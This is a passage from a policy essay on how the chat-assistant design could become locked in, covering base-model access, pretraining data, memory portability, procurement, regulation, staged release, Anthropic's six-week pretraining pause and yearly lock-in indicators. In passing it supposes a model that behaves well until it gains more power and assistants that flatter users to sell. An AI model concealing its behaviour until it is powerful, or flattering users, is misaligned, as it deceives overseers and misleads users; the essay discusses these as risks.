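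Access to base models would help developers who want to build something other than a chat assistant. A small company cannot pretrain a leading model, and OpenAI has been withdrawing the base models it used to offer. Governments could pay AI companies to keep recent base models available to outside researchers. A base model may lack the refusals that companies add in post-training, so giving supervised access to the most capable ones would be safer than publishing them.

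Clean pretraining data could limit how much new models inherit the assistant character from AI-written text. A public archive could combine text from before ChatGPT with newer text that publishers have labelled as written by people or by AI. Labelling is much easier when text is published than years later. But developers can already change the traits they know about with little extra training, so the archive would mainly protect against traits that nobody has noticed.

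Portable memory makes it easier for users to switch systems. Existing export tools mostly help people move from one chat assistant to another, but a better format could help them move to a different design. In the earlier example, someone's history was worth 5 points, a system without conversation could use only 2 of them, and exporting took 1 point of effort, so that system had to be more than 4 points better to be worth switching to. If the file listed facts such as allergies and appointments separately from preferences about conversation, the new system might be able to use 4 of the 5 points. It would then need to be just over 2 points better.

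### Purchases, laws and releases

Governments can be the first customers for an unfamiliar design. A tax office could ask suppliers for a way to answer taxpayers' questions accurately and let them offer a form, a calculator or a chat assistant. It could also reserve a tenth of its budget for less common designs. This would help makers of modular services, who may otherwise each wait for the others to start.

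Government buyers can also break what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In Genus and Stirling's example, electricity planners expect demand to grow and build more power stations, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand grows as forecast. The same could happen with chat assistants if companies build for chat because they expect everyone to want it. But government buyers can also cause lock-in, as the US Navy did with light-water reactors.

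Laws add less to lock-in if they regulate outcomes rather than interfaces. Some chatbot laws require break reminders, which make sense only for a system that people talk to for hours. A duty to measure and reduce harm to children would apply equally to an agent or a tutoring tool. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that small technical advances can take a product outside a clumsy legal definition, as happened with attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. But regulators cannot measure very rare harms in time, so for those they still need to require particular tests and safeguards.

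Review dates stop a law from preserving an old design by neglect. A law could require legislators to re-examine its definitions every three years, even if no scandal has prompted them to. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, because a deadlocked legislature could let a useful protection lapse.

Staged release limits how many people adopt a design before there is evidence about it. Suppose a new kind of assistant seriously harms one user in 100,000. A release to 10,000 people would probably reveal nothing, since there is a 90 percent chance that none of them would be harmed. A release to a million would harm about ten people, and a release to all 1.2 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users at once would harm about 12,000. A company that stopped at a million and looked carefully could find the problem while the product was still easy to withdraw. Staged release works best for harms that appear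 quickly. It would do little about a slow loss of skills or a model that behaves well until it has more power.

Biologists used a similar approach in the early 1970s, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They assessed the risks, then resumed the experiments under stricter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this could have been due to either good judgement or luck.

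### How much time a delay buys

AI companies can also slow down. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

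The delay may add very little time before dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The added time is short because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei has proposed that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because they could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result is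 not an independent check on Lifland's estimates.

All these figures describe the time until AI reaches certain capabilities, not the time until the chat assistant becomes locked in. A pause in training may not change the latter at all, because while Anthropic waits, people keep forming habits around existing assistants and firms keep building software for them. A delay helps only if researchers use it to learn something. Six weeks is long enough to retrain a small model with different data and test it, but far too short to find out how a new design affects people who use it for a year.

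In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time". That option is worth developing early for the same reason an alternative design is. They also warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

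### Will competition override design choices?

That competitive pressure could also undo any design choice a company makes for safety. MacAskill and Davidson raise this objection to their own view that AI character matters. The character that sells best might help with almost anything, rarely refuse and perhaps flatter its users. Users' instructions also limit the effect of character. If someone asks for a calculation with one correct answer, an honest assistant and a dishonest one may both give that answer.

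The first of their four replies is that competition leaves some room for choice. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and during rapid AI progress customers may not have time to punish decisions that cost a company only a little. Users also often lack a fixed goal. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may be happy with several kinds of answer, including one that helps them think through the question.

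They also reply that sales hardly depend on how an assistant behaves in rare crises, and that the first AI systems people meet shape what they demand later. For example, the public might come to tolerate or condemn companies that let users train away an assistant's ethical limits. Finally, governments will make demands once AI is powerful enough to threaten them, and companies could negotiate acceptable behaviour in advance rather than during a crisis.

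The replies are convincing about rare situations but less so about everyday ones. A company can decide how its assistant would respond to a coup without losing customers, but it may not be able to sell a cold assistant to people who want a warm one. Competition can also narrow the choice of designs. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that rivals may concentrate on perfecting the same technology and stop exploring others.

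In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the method works only for practices that recruits notice. But it suggests that companies compete for recruits as well as customers.

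If competition is as powerful as the objection assumes, voluntary promises will not keep a safer design in use. Governments would have to change what companies gain from using one, through procurement rules or by making sellers pay for harm. The objection therefore weakens the case for relying on good intentions more than the case for preparing alternatives.

### Signs to watch each year

A yearly measure of lock-in should track how hard it is to leave the design, not how many people use it. An independent body could publish the following figures:

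| What to measure | Mechanism | Sign of growing lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving a standard set of programs to a rival chat assistant and to a system without conversation | Complementary investments | Leaving the design becomes more expensive, even if changing vendors becomes cheaper |
| Share of a user's stored memory that a different kind of system can use | Switching costs | The share falls |
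| Number of recent base models open to outside developers, and how far they trail the best | Access to base models | Fewer models or a wider gap |
| Number of examples needed to train an unfamiliar character into a new base model | Inheritance through training | The number rises with each generation |
| Number of other designs with regular users and a published safety record | Learning about alternatives | The number falls |
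| Share of AI laws that cover only conversational systems and have no review date | Regulation | The share rises |
| Time between the discovery of a serious flaw and its removal from products | All of them | The time grows |

AI companies already have much of the data. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2023 what share of its GPT traffic used the chat interface. Other figures would require new tests that involve moving standard programs between systems, but an AI agent could do most of that work.

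An experiment could help show whether people use chat assistants out of habit or preference. Researchers would pay a random sample of chat users to do certain tasks with another kind of system for a month, then let them choose between the two. If most returned to chat, they probably preferred it. If many stayed with the new system, even though few people had tried it before, habit or the effort of switching had probably been keeping them away. Repeating the experiment each year with new participants would show whether that barrier was growing.
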